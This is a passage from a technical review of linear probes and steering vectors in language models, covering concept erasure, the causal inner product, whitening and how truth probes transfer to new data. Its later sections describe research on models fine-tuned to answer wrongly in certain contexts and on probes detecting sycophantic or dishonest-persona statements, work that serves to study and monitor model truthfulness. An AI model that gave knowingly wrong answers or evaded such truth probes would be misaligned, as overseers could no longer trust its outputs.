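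LEACE made the class means equal, but the information remained in the covariances, which still differed between the classes. For example, suppose two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, have mean zero in both classes, with a covariance of 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. Every linear score then has the same average in both classes, but the product x₁x₂ averages 0.8 in one and −0.8 in the other. A quadratic classifier can use such products directly. Layers that set negative values to zero can approximate them, which makes the concept linearly readable again in later layers.

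Repeating the erasure during training doesn't necessarily stop a network from using the feature. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small artificial network whose best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. When they refitted the projection every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the feature between refits. When they refitted it every 10 steps or more often, linear probes could barely detect the feature, but accuracy stayed at 0.80 even after a fresh erasure, and a nonlinear probe could predict the feature almost perfectly. These networks kept training after the edit. A language model with fixed weights can't learn a new encoding in response, although its later layers may already be able to read a nonlinear one.

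Differences can also survive within subgroups. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier then used these representations to predict people's professions. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited data brought the gap back to 0.158. Equal means for men and women overall don't imply equal means among nurses or among surgeons, which may explain part of the remaining gap. For such cases, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a constraint within each class of the main task.

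### Whether the model used the concept

Successful erasure shows that the concept was linearly readable, but it doesn't show that the model used it. Suppose a model's output depends only on the second channel of the two-channel example. LEACE removes the concept completely from the activations, but the output stays the same because x₂ is unchanged. A change in behaviour after erasure doesn't prove that the model used the concept either, because replacing x₁ with −2x₂ also disturbs any unrelated computation that uses the first channel.

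The choice of erasure method can therefore change which layer appears to depend most on a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Linear probes predicted part of speech best in earlier layers. Because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, its effect at layer 6 is weak evidence that BERT depends on part of speech there.

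They also erased part of speech from every layer of several larger language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the activations that follow. In LLaMA 7B, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69, so the damage was not caused only by losing 17 dimensions per layer. An orthogonal method that ignores the covariance raised the error to 3.24, which would have made the model seem far more dependent on part of speech.

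Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. This is plausible, but LEACE probably did other damage. After erasure, three of the four Pythia models they tested had higher error than a baseline that uses only word frequencies, and losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than that baseline.

A more direct test measures information through the model's own predictions instead of a separate probe. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu et al., 2023) studied verbal number, the difference between "walks" and "walk". It used LEACE to find a one-dimensional subspace and split each activation into a component in that subspace and a remainder. It then paired components with remainders from different contexts, so that neither could carry information merely through its correlation with the other.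 Without the component, the model's predictions lost 78% of their information about number in GPT-2 large and 76% in Llama 2. The component alone held only 52% and 55%, respectively. In GPT-2 large, the two parts together accounted for 74% of the information, so about a quarter was available only when both came from the same context.

Even this incomplete direction was enough to control the verb's number. Guerner and colleagues replaced the component along it with one from a context that called for a singular or a plural verb. The models then preferred the form that context called for almost as reliably as they had originally preferred the correct one. The same procedure failed for grammatical gender in a small French model, where erasure had removed only 57% of the information and the component alone held 34%.

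## The causal inner product and the choice of how to measure angles

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) take the covariance of the vectors that a model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary, whereas almost every covariance matrix so far has described how activations vary. They use the inverse of this covariance to turn a direction that reads a concept into one that changes it, which is the reverse of what the inverse covariance does in discriminant analysis.

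### Concepts as pairs of words

At the end of its computation, a language model turns the last token's activation x into a probability for every possible next token. Each token y in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector γ(y), and

P(y | x) ∝ exp(x·γ(y))

Park and colleagues call x, taken after the final layer, the context embedding.

They define a concept as a factor of variation in the output that one can change in isolation. The concept male→female corresponds to counterfactual pairs such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"), which differ only in gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, since a word can't be both French and Russian.

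The definition covers only concepts that a single token can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. A pair can also be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and rank in a pack of cards.

### One vector to read and another to write

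Suppose that the difference γ(queen) − γ(king) and the corresponding differences for all other pairs are positive multiples of a single vector γ_W. This vector is the unembedding representation of the concept W. When we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the normalising constant cancels:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = x·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a(x·γ_W)

where a is a positive number that depends on the pair. So γ_W works like the weight vector of a probe, and what it reads is the model's own preference between the two words. Park and colleagues regard it as an ideal probe. If French texts were more often about men, a trained probe for gender might pick up on the language as well, but γ_W would not.

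For writing, they compare contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". These should change the probability of one value of W without affecting any separable concept Z. If the differences between the activations of all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector v_W, this is the embedding representation. Applying the formula above to both concepts gives

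v_W·γ_W > 0 and v_W·γ_Z = 0 for every separable Z

Adding cv_W to an activation therefore changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in proportion to c and leaves the log-odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

Under this definition, the mean difference between well-matched contexts is the writing direction, and no covariance is involved. But contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so Park and colleagues construct v_W from word pairs.

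Adding γ_W itself to the activation can change other concepts too. In a two-dimensional example with four words, "king" is (0, 0), "queen" is (1, 0), "roi" is (0.6, 0.8) and "reine" is (1.6, 0.8). Then γ_W is (1, 0) for gender and γ_Z is (0.6, 0.8) for English→French. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of the female word by 1 and those of the French word by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead also raises the log-odds of the female word by 1, but leaves those of the French word unchanged.

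This example uses the same numbers as the earlier one about truth and an interfering feature, but swaps the roles of the probe and the steering vector. Here the reading directions are 53 degrees apart, so the steering vector, rather than the probe, has to tilt.

### An inner product that joins them

The angle of 53 degrees has no meaning by itself. The model's probabilities depend only on the products x·γ(y), so we can replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every x with (A⁻¹)ᵀx, for any invertible matrix A, without changing any predictions. This replacement can change the angle between γ_W and γ_Z to almost any other. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

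Park and colleagues settle the matter with a principle: separable concepts should be orthogonal. A causal inner product is a symmetric, positive definite matrix M with

γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for all causally separable W and Z

Any such M also converts reading directions into writing directions. The vector Mγ_W has a positive product with γ_W, because M is positive definite, and a product of zero with γ_Z for every separable concept Z, so it satisfies the two conditions for v_W. If γ_W and the directions of the separable concepts form a basis of the space, only one direction meets both conditions, so Mγ_W points along v_W.

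A causal inner product may not exist, because at most d non-zero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. If a model represents more than d concepts that can all vary independently of one another, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, no M can satisfy the definition exactly.

### Estimating it from the vocabulary

Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a token picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives no information about its value on a separable one. For instance, knowing that a random word is French doesn't help us guess whether it refers to a woman. Formally, the scores v_W·γ and v_Z·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

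Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Take d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis, scale each direction to length one under M, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality then means

GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

The writing directions are the columns of MG. Because the scores are uncorrelated, their covariance matrix, GᵀMCMG, is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. Since GᵀM is the inverse of G, this gives

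C = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, or GᵀC⁻¹G = D

If D is the identity, M equals C⁻¹, and the writing direction is

v_W = C⁻¹γ_W

In the four-word example, C is [0.34, 0.12; 0.12, 0.16] and C⁻¹γ_W is (4, −3), which points along (1, −0.75), as it should.

The derivation assumes that all pairs for a concept share one direction, that a causal inner product exists, and that the model has d mutually separable concepts, which for LLaMA-2-7B means 4,096 of them. It also assumes that the concepts are uncorrelated in the vocabulary, which matters in practice because changing one of two correlated concepts with C⁻¹γ_W would also change the other. If "king" and "reine" each appeared three times in the vocabulary list for every "queen" and "roi", gender and language would have a correlation of 0.5, and C⁻¹γ_W would lower the log-odds of French by half as much as it raised the log-odds of the female word.

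Even if all the assumptions hold, D remains free, because M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and orthogonality imposes only d(d − 1)/2 conditions on them. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing D and set it to the identity. For the d concepts in the basis, a different D changes only the lengths of their writing vectors. For other concepts, it changes the directions too. Suppose a third concept has the direction γ_W + γ_Z. Under a causal inner product that gives γ_W and γ_Z equal length, this direction makes an angle of 45 degrees with γ_W. Under another causal inner product that makes γ_W twice as long as γ_Z, the angle is 27 degrees.

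C⁻¹γ_W can also be justified without the assumptions about separable concepts. Adding v to an activation changes each token's logit (the number x·γ(y) in the exponent) by v·γ(y). Across the vocabulary, these changes have variance vᵀCv. Among all vectors that change the target log-odds by a given amount, C⁻¹γ_W has the smallest variance, so it disturbs the other tokens' relative logits least. This is the edit G⁻¹β from the discussion of known predictors, with C as the measure of an edit's size.

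This measure gives a fragment of a rare word as much weight as a likely next word. The covariance from the 2026 paper on softmax avoids this by weighting tokens by their current probability. Park and colleagues also object there that the earlier approach used only differences between logits. Suppose the probabilities of "king", "King" and "friend" are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and an edit raises the logit of "friend" by 3. The odds of "king" against "King" are still 3 to 1, but "friend" now has a probability of 0.83.

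The probability-weighted covariance matrix cannot always be inverted. If the model assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle", for example, the matrix has no variation along the direction from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal, as in ridge regression, and take many short steps.

### The tests in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

The 2023 experiments test 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, an open model by Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Of the concepts, 22 come from a standard collection of word analogies, such as verb→past tense, four are pairs of languages, and one contrasts frequent words with rare synonyms. Park and colleagues estimate γ_W for each concept as the mean difference between the two word vectors in a pair, averaged over 4 to 63 pairs.

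They first check that the word pairs for a concept share a direction. They leave out one pair at a time, estimate γ_W from the others and project the omitted pair onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted pairs align with γ_W much better than random pairs of words do. The exception is thing→part, as in "bus" and "seats".

Next, Park and colleagues compute the inner products between all the concepts. Under C⁻¹, most pairs are nearly orthogonal, apart from groups of related concepts, such as the ten concerning verbs. In LLaMA-2 the ordinary inner product gives similar results, which Park and colleagues call surprising. The main differences are that frequent→infrequent overlaps with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary inner product but with far fewer under C⁻¹, and that English→French overlaps with French→German only under C⁻¹. The contrast is much clearer in Gemma-2B, where only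 C⁻¹ separates related from unrelated concepts. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for its input and output tokens. They present the comparison as heat maps, without a summary number.

One test of whether a concept can be read from activations uses random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French→Spanish direction separates the two sets of activations, but the male→female direction doesn't.

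To test changing a concept, they collect 15 contexts that the model would continue with "king" and add C⁻¹γ_W to their representations. The male→female vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and hardly changes those of "King" against "king". After "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of this vector makes "queen" the most likely next word and drops "king" from the top five.

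This result adds less than it seems to, because the experiment mostly measures the same products between vocabulary vectors again. Adding a vector v after the final layer changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), whatever the context. Park and colleagues also did not repeat the experiment with γ_W itself as the steering vector, which would have shown whether the covariance was needed.

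In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the method to 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They whiten the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B and estimate a vector for each category with a form of discriminant analysis over its words. The vector for plant→animal raises the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It should not change the odds of mammal words against reptile words, and the average change in those log-odds is only −0.06. However, the standard deviation is 1.2, so the odds between an individual mammal word and an individual reptile word often change by a factor of three or more.

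### Two covariances with opposite jobs

Discriminant analysis and the causal inner product use an inverse covariance for opposite conversions.

| | Discriminant analysis | Causal inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of | activations within a class (Σ) | unembedding vectors over the vocabulary (C) |
| Starts from | writing direction δ | reading direction γ_W |
| Inverse covariance gives | reading direction Σ⁻¹δ | writing direction C⁻¹γ_W |

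A change of coordinates shows that Σ⁻¹ produces a weight vector and C⁻¹ produces a displacement. If x becomes Ax, then Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and Σ⁻¹δ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹δ, as a weight vector must. The unembedding vectors become (A⁻¹)ᵀγ, so C becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀCA⁻¹ and C⁻¹γ_W becomes AC⁻¹γ_W, as a displacement must. C⁻¹ therefore corresponds to Σ, not Σ⁻¹. Whitening the vocabulary with C^(−1/2) means multiplying the activations by C^(1/2), which generally doesn't whiten them.

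The two methods agree if C = kΣ⁻¹ for some positive number k. Suppose the vocabulary's reading direction is also the best probe, so that γ_W = Σ⁻¹δ. Then

C⁻¹γ_W = (1/k)ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ/k

and the causal inner product turns the probe back into the mean difference, just as Haufe and colleagues' conversion from filter to pattern does. Without this proportionality, the result can be quite different. For the leaning clouds, where δ is (2, 0) and the probe points along (1, −0.8), it depends on C as follows.

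| Vocabulary covariance C | C⁻¹γ_W points along | Angle to δ |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to Σ⁻¹ | (1, 0) | 0° |
| the same in all directions | (1, −0.8) | 39° |
| proportional to Σ | (1, −0.98) | 44° |

In the second case, using the causal inner product means steering with the probe's own weights. In the third case, the vector has in effect been divided by Σ twice.

For agreement on every direction, C must be proportional to Σ⁻¹, but a weaker condition is enough for particular concepts. In the four-word example, the writing directions are v_W = (1, −0.75) for gender and v_Z = (0, 1.25) for language. If gender and language also vary independently across contexts, with variances p and q, the covariance of the activations is pv_Wv_Wᵀ + qv_Zv_Zᵀ. Multiplying it by γ_W gives pv_W, because v_Z·γ_W is zero. Both covariances therefore give the direction v_W for any p and q, even though C is proportional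 to the inverse of the activation covariance only if p equals q.

Nobody seems to have compared the two matrices directly in a language model. The closest measurement is in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), which studied 17 models using a version of C computed separately for each language. It measured where activation mean differences lie among the eigenvectors of C, ordered from highest variance to lowest. On average over the models, a random vector has half its squared length in the leading eigenvectors that account for 76% of the variance. For the mean differences of 27 concepts, reaching half the squared length takes the leading eigenvectors that account for 93% of the variance, so these differences lie mostly in directions along which the vocabulary varies little. Differences between the unembedding vectors of word pairs instead concentrate in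 high-variance directions.

Acharya and colleagues suggest that models may rotate meaning into quiet directions as they process a text. The causal inner product's relation v_W = C⁻¹γ_W would also produce a similar pattern, at least qualitatively. The relation divides the component of γ_W along each eigenvector of C by the variance along that eigenvector, so a writing direction has relatively more weight on the quiet directions than the corresponding reading direction does.

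Their linear probes fit it less well. If C were proportional to Σ⁻¹, a probe should lie further towards the high-variance end than the mean difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, the two score almost the same on a measure of concentration (−0.167 for probes and −0.159 for mean differences, where negative values mean low-variance directions). However, the probes have a ridge penalty, which pulls them towards the mean difference and could hide a difference between the two.

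LLaMA-2 provides indirect evidence against proportionality. Nguyen and Leng plotted the singular values of the centred vocabulary matrix for the 7B and 13B chat models and found them tightly clustered after leaving out the top and bottom 1%. This means C is nearly uniform across most directions, which also explains why the ordinary inner product worked almost as well as the causal one in that model. Transformer activations usually vary far more in a few directions than in the rest, and if that holds for LLaMA-2's final layer, Σ⁻¹ can't be nearly uniform as well.

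### How much orthogonality comes for free

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a December 2024 post by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, challenges the evidence from orthogonality. They applied the published code to five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The vectors for these categories showed the same orthogonality as those for animals. The animal categories also showed this orthogonality when they replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random ones.

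In their explanation, whitening pushes all the word vectors toward being orthogonal to one another. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, it can make them exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy of categories will then satisfy the theorems about orthogonality. Real vocabularies have more words than dimensions, but random vectors in d dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two of them has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B.

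We can make the effect of whitening more precise. Let c₁, c₂, … be the variances of the word vectors along the eigenvectors of C. For two random words, with vectors centred on the vocabulary mean, the average squared inner product divided by the square of the average squared length is

(c₁² + c₂² + …) / (c₁ + c₂ + …)²

This ratio is at least 1/d, and it equals 1/d only when all the variances are equal. Whitening makes them equal, so it minimises the typical overlap between words for every vocabulary, whether or not the model has learned anything. When concepts in Gemma look more orthogonal under C⁻¹ than under the ordinary inner product, part of the improvement therefore comes from whitening itself.

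The definition of a causal inner product doesn't guard against this, since it requires certain products to be zero and none to be large. Golechha and colleagues note that it would even allow a rule under which any two different vectors have product zero. (Such a rule isn't an inner product, because a vector and its double must have a non-zero product, but whitening in high dimensions comes close for unrelated vectors.)

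Whitening also changes which directions determine an angle. In image embeddings, *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) found that the leading directions carry 66% to 69% of the squared length. After whitening, k of the d directions carry exactly k/d of it. In the image model CLIP, the 95 leading directions out of 768 then carry 12%. Whitened angles therefore depend mostly on the many directions along which the data originally varied little.

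The critics' other main example is that joy words look orthogonal to sadness, though one might expect them to point the opposite way. This is weaker evidence than the nonsense categories. A sentence about feelings can make both joy words and sadness words more likely, so their vectors needn't be opposed.

The final version of Park and colleagues' paper on hierarchies, published in 2025, includes controls relevant to the criticism. One prediction is that the vector for a parent category, such as animal, is orthogonal to the difference between the child and parent vectors, such as mammal minus animal. The measured cosines are close to zero. They are far from zero when the parent is chosen at random, but this control is weak. If the vectors for the child and the random parent are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting the parent from the child always gives a vector whose cosine with the parent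 is −0.71.

A second control shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. The cosines stayed near zero even then, because every mammal word is also an animal word, so the estimates for the two categories share words. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the child category's words were no longer all among the parent's. The cosines still stayed near zero with the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. Some of the orthogonality therefore depends on what the model has learned.

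Their test on held-out words is more convincing. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, scaled so that members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored near 1 with the real vectors and near 0 with the shuffled ones. A list of unrelated words should fail this test because the words share nothing that could carry over to new ones. The result is good evidence that word categories have directions, but it doesn't show that C⁻¹ is the right way to measure the angles between them, since the test doesn't compare C⁻¹ with any other choice.

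### Tests on activations

Nguyen and Leng applied the whitened geometry to activations instead of word vectors, which let them study concepts such as truthfulness. They took pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, scaled each pair's activation difference to length one, and added up the results. They measured length either in the ordinary way or after multiplying the difference by C^(1/2). In LLaMA-2 models, the two versions and the plain mean difference gave very similar directions, especially from the middle layers on.

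Nguyen and Leng attribute the similarity to the flat spectrum of C. But the similarity would probably be high in other models too, because mapping back to the original coordinates cancels the covariance, as it does for any whitened mean difference. The covariance remains only in the lengths, so it affects only how much weight each pair gets in the average.

In a steering test at the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, their directions moved "king" towards "queen" and towards "King" as intended, while the French→Spanish direction had little effect. Differences between activations therefore worked as writing directions without being multiplied by C⁻¹, which is what the definition of v_W would suggest.

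Acharya and colleagues originally wanted to use the causal inner product to transfer concept directions from one language to another. They whitened both languages' representations, aligned them with a rotation, and compared this with rotation alone. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening did better 50.3% of the time. Whitening with fake covariance matrices, which had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, did better 51.0% of the time.

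This is evidence against using C to translate between languages, but less clearly evidence against the causal inner product. The paper's formula multiplies the source vector by C^(−1/2), which is correct for unembedding vectors, but its concept vectors come from activations, which would need C^(1/2).

Another of their experiments supports C as a measure of side effects. In Gemma and Llama models, pushing activations along the high-variance eigenvectors of C raised prediction error on text more than pushing along the low-variance ones did, as expected if the spread in logit changes is vᵀCv.

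*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) examined 28 contrasts between languages in three models and found them largely separable under a covariance-adjusted inner product. But whitening makes many directions nearly orthogonal by default, so near-zero inner products between these contrasts would be weak evidence of separability without a comparison with random contrasts.

### Why ordinary angles sometimes work

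Ordinary angles between representations are sometimes meaningful, which is odd if training determines the representations only up to an invertible matrix. The training algorithm may explain this. Changing coordinates doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it does affect gradient descent, because the size of each step depends on ordinary length. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, the resulting bias can make independent concepts almost orthogonal in the ordinary sense.

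Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, reach a similar conclusion for image models from different requirements. They require that linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts, such as a cat on a person, work on all other combinations, and that their predicted probabilities don't depend on which combinations were used for training. They prove that, for classifiers trained by gradient descent, each concept must contribute its own vector to the embedding, and the vectors for changes in different concepts must be orthogonal. They find that CLIP and similar models have this structure only partially, but that models with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

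If the ordinary inner product were causal in this sense for a language model's vocabulary, γ_W and v_W would coincide, and one could steer with the reading direction unchanged. LLaMA-2 may be close to this case, but Gemma-2B is not. The evidence for both models concerns the final layer, where the unembedding vectors act directly on the activation. Park and colleagues state in their paper on hierarchies that whitening by the vocabulary works only at that layer. Researchers usually steer at middle layers, where many computations still separate the activation from the vocabulary and where C⁻¹γ_W has no established counterpart.

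## How the directions read data unlike their training data

On data like its training data, a probe can classify better than the mean difference by using features that merely accompany the concept. If so, its advantage should shrink when those features change. In the two-channel example of Haufe and colleagues, this happens even when the class means stay the same. The probe weights the channels (1, 2) because the second channel cancels noise in the first. If the covariance of the channels is 0.30 in new data instead of −0.30, adding the second channel increases the noise, and the probe's AUROC falls from above 0.99 to 0.90. The mean difference uses only the first channel, and its AUROC stays at 0.98.

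The constructed truth examples showed that a probe can also be the better direction after a shift in the data, if truth itself is easy to read. The formulas therefore don't determine which direction will transfer better to new data.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an extreme case of a probe relying on an accompanying feature. The probe was trained to detect a concept in representations that contained only a feature for a different task. When the labels for the concept and the other task were uncorrelated, the probe scored about 50%, which is chance. Its accuracy rose as the labels became more correlated, although the concept was still absent. Held-out examples from the same source can't expose this problem, because they contain the same correlation. A mean difference would have the same problem, since it would point along the other task's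 feature.

### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

The final version of *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) tests probes on kinds of statements they were not trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained the probes on sentences that say which country a city is in, or on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", with or without the opposite statements. The test sets also included Spanish words with English translations, pairs of city sentences joined by "and" or "or", and three collections of more varied claims from earlier research.

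The covariance correction was applied only within the training dataset, so the transfer results compare the plain mean difference with logistic regression. They don't show how well discriminant analysis would have transferred.

On average across the test sets, the mean difference was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7B model and about as accurate in the 13B and 70B models. Both kinds of probe generally transferred better in the larger models, where both kinds classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly after training on "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences.

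Adding opposites to the training data improved average accuracy, but for city sentences the gain came mostly from one test set, the Spanish translations with "not" inserted. Adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" sentences also helped on datasets unrelated to numbers, which fits the idea that features with opposite correlations cancel. But one of the two researchers wrote in an online comment that adding negated statements usually made transfer to ordinary statements slightly worse in the 13B model.

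Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish probable text from improbable text, a property that correlates with truth in some datasets. The training texts were not factual claims, and each ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The probes did well on the Spanish translations, where a sentence's log-probability has a correlation of 0.95 with its truth. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where probable sentences tend to be false.

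*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a February 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, provides the missing test of discriminant analysis. It compares eight ways of finding a truth direction in Llama-2-13B-chat, using 18 datasets and ten layers, which gives about 1,500 probes. A probe's score on a new dataset is its accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. The best probe overall, a mean difference, scored 92.8% on average. Most methods, including logistic regression, did about equally well. Discriminant analysis did clearly worse, although it did better than the mean difference on its own training datasets. In another online comment, the researcher who had described the effect of negated statements reported this pattern from Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

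This result is expected from the covariance argument, but small samples may have contributed to it. Each probe had 400 training questions, while an activation in this model has 5,120 dimensions, so the estimated covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. The percentages also make weak probes look better than they are. If the best probe on a two-answer dataset reaches 60% accuracy, guessing, which gets 50%, recovers 83% of that accuracy.

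### Models trained to be wrong

True statements in these datasets can differ from false ones in ways nobody has noticed. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead built a known confound into the models. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

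In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe trained there could learn to detect either. In Bob's contexts, the two differ. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues train a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and apply it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They score the result on a scale where 0 is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels (0.53 on average) and 1 is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts (0.87).

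| Task | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Science questions | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Addition | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Multiplication | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
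| Modular addition | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Squaring | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The overall figures also include two datasets, on capitals and authors, where the two ends of the scale are too close together for separate scores to mean much. Logistic regression and the mean difference tie overall, and discriminant analysis again comes last. Logistic regression wins all four language and knowledge tasks in the table, but the mean difference beats it on all five arithmetic tasks.

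Mallen and colleagues tested the two shifts separately. The mean difference transferred better than logistic regression and discriminant analysis from easy questions to hard ones, but not from Alice's contexts to Bob's. The second result isn't surprising, because the model's upcoming answer varies exactly with truth in Alice's examples, so δ contains both. Avoiding the covariance correction doesn't remove a feature that is perfectly confounded with the concept.

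Probes on middle layers still mostly tracked the truth in Bob's contexts, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answer. The table compares probes at the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as possible on data like its training data.

The tie between logistic regression and the mean difference also depends on how the models acquired their quirk. The table's figures come from models fine-tuned with small add-on matrices. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, logistic regression scored 0.63 and the mean difference 0.57. The mean difference did better in Mistral 7B when varied prompts all ended with the same question about factual correctness, scoring 0.78 to logistic regression's 0.57. The best method overall, with a score of 0.75, was a logistic regression that takes as input each question's activations with both possible answers attached.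 The mean difference's score rose to 0.72 with the same input.

### Medical answers in four writing styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested probes on somewhat newer models and varied only how the text was written. They had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100.

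| Model | Drop in AUROC, logistic regression | Drop in AUROC, mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.126 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Average | 0.095 | 0.075 |

The mean difference lost less in every model, but most of the average advantage comes from Qwen. With 100 test questions, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The advantage is clearer for clinical shorthand, the style furthest from the training text. On that style, the mean difference had a higher AUROC than the logistic probe in all four models, by 0.070 on average, even though the researchers had chosen the layer to suit the probe.

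Mishra and colleagues blame the ridge penalty in the logistic regression, which they think ties the probe too closely to textbook prose. That is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because the penalty pulls a probe towards the mean difference. More likely, the penalty was too weak to stop the probe from relying on features specific to textbook prose.

Mixing all four styles in the training data raised the logistic probe's AUROC on the three other styles by 0.061, which recovers about two thirds of the loss without changing the method. The probe lost 0.03 on medical specialties absent from its training data, 0.12 on one other exam collection and 0.21 on another. Rewriting questions from the last collection in the style of the training questions made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). Mishra and colleagues suspect that the wrong answers in that collection are constructed differently.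 They didn't report results for the mean difference on these collections, so it isn't known whether it would have lost less.

### A cosine that predicts transfer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected five kinds of true and false statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They trained mean differences, discriminants and logistic regressions on activations of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Logistic regression, the trained probe, had the highest average AUROC on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on, so they used it for the rest of the study. The comparison slightly favoured it, because they had used logistic regression to pick the candidate layers.

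Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement generally worked well on the others. They did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user and on statements made after an instruction to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. The model may therefore have a common truth direction that training on one kind of statement doesn't find.

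The ordinary cosine between two probes was a poor guide to whether one would work on the other's data. Ying and colleagues propose a weighted version:

cos_T(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀTw_B / (√(w_AᵀTw_A) √(w_BᵀTw_B))

Here w_A is the probe being transferred, w_B is a probe trained on the new kind of data, and T is the total covariance of that data. Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit of AUROC on the weighted cosine had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

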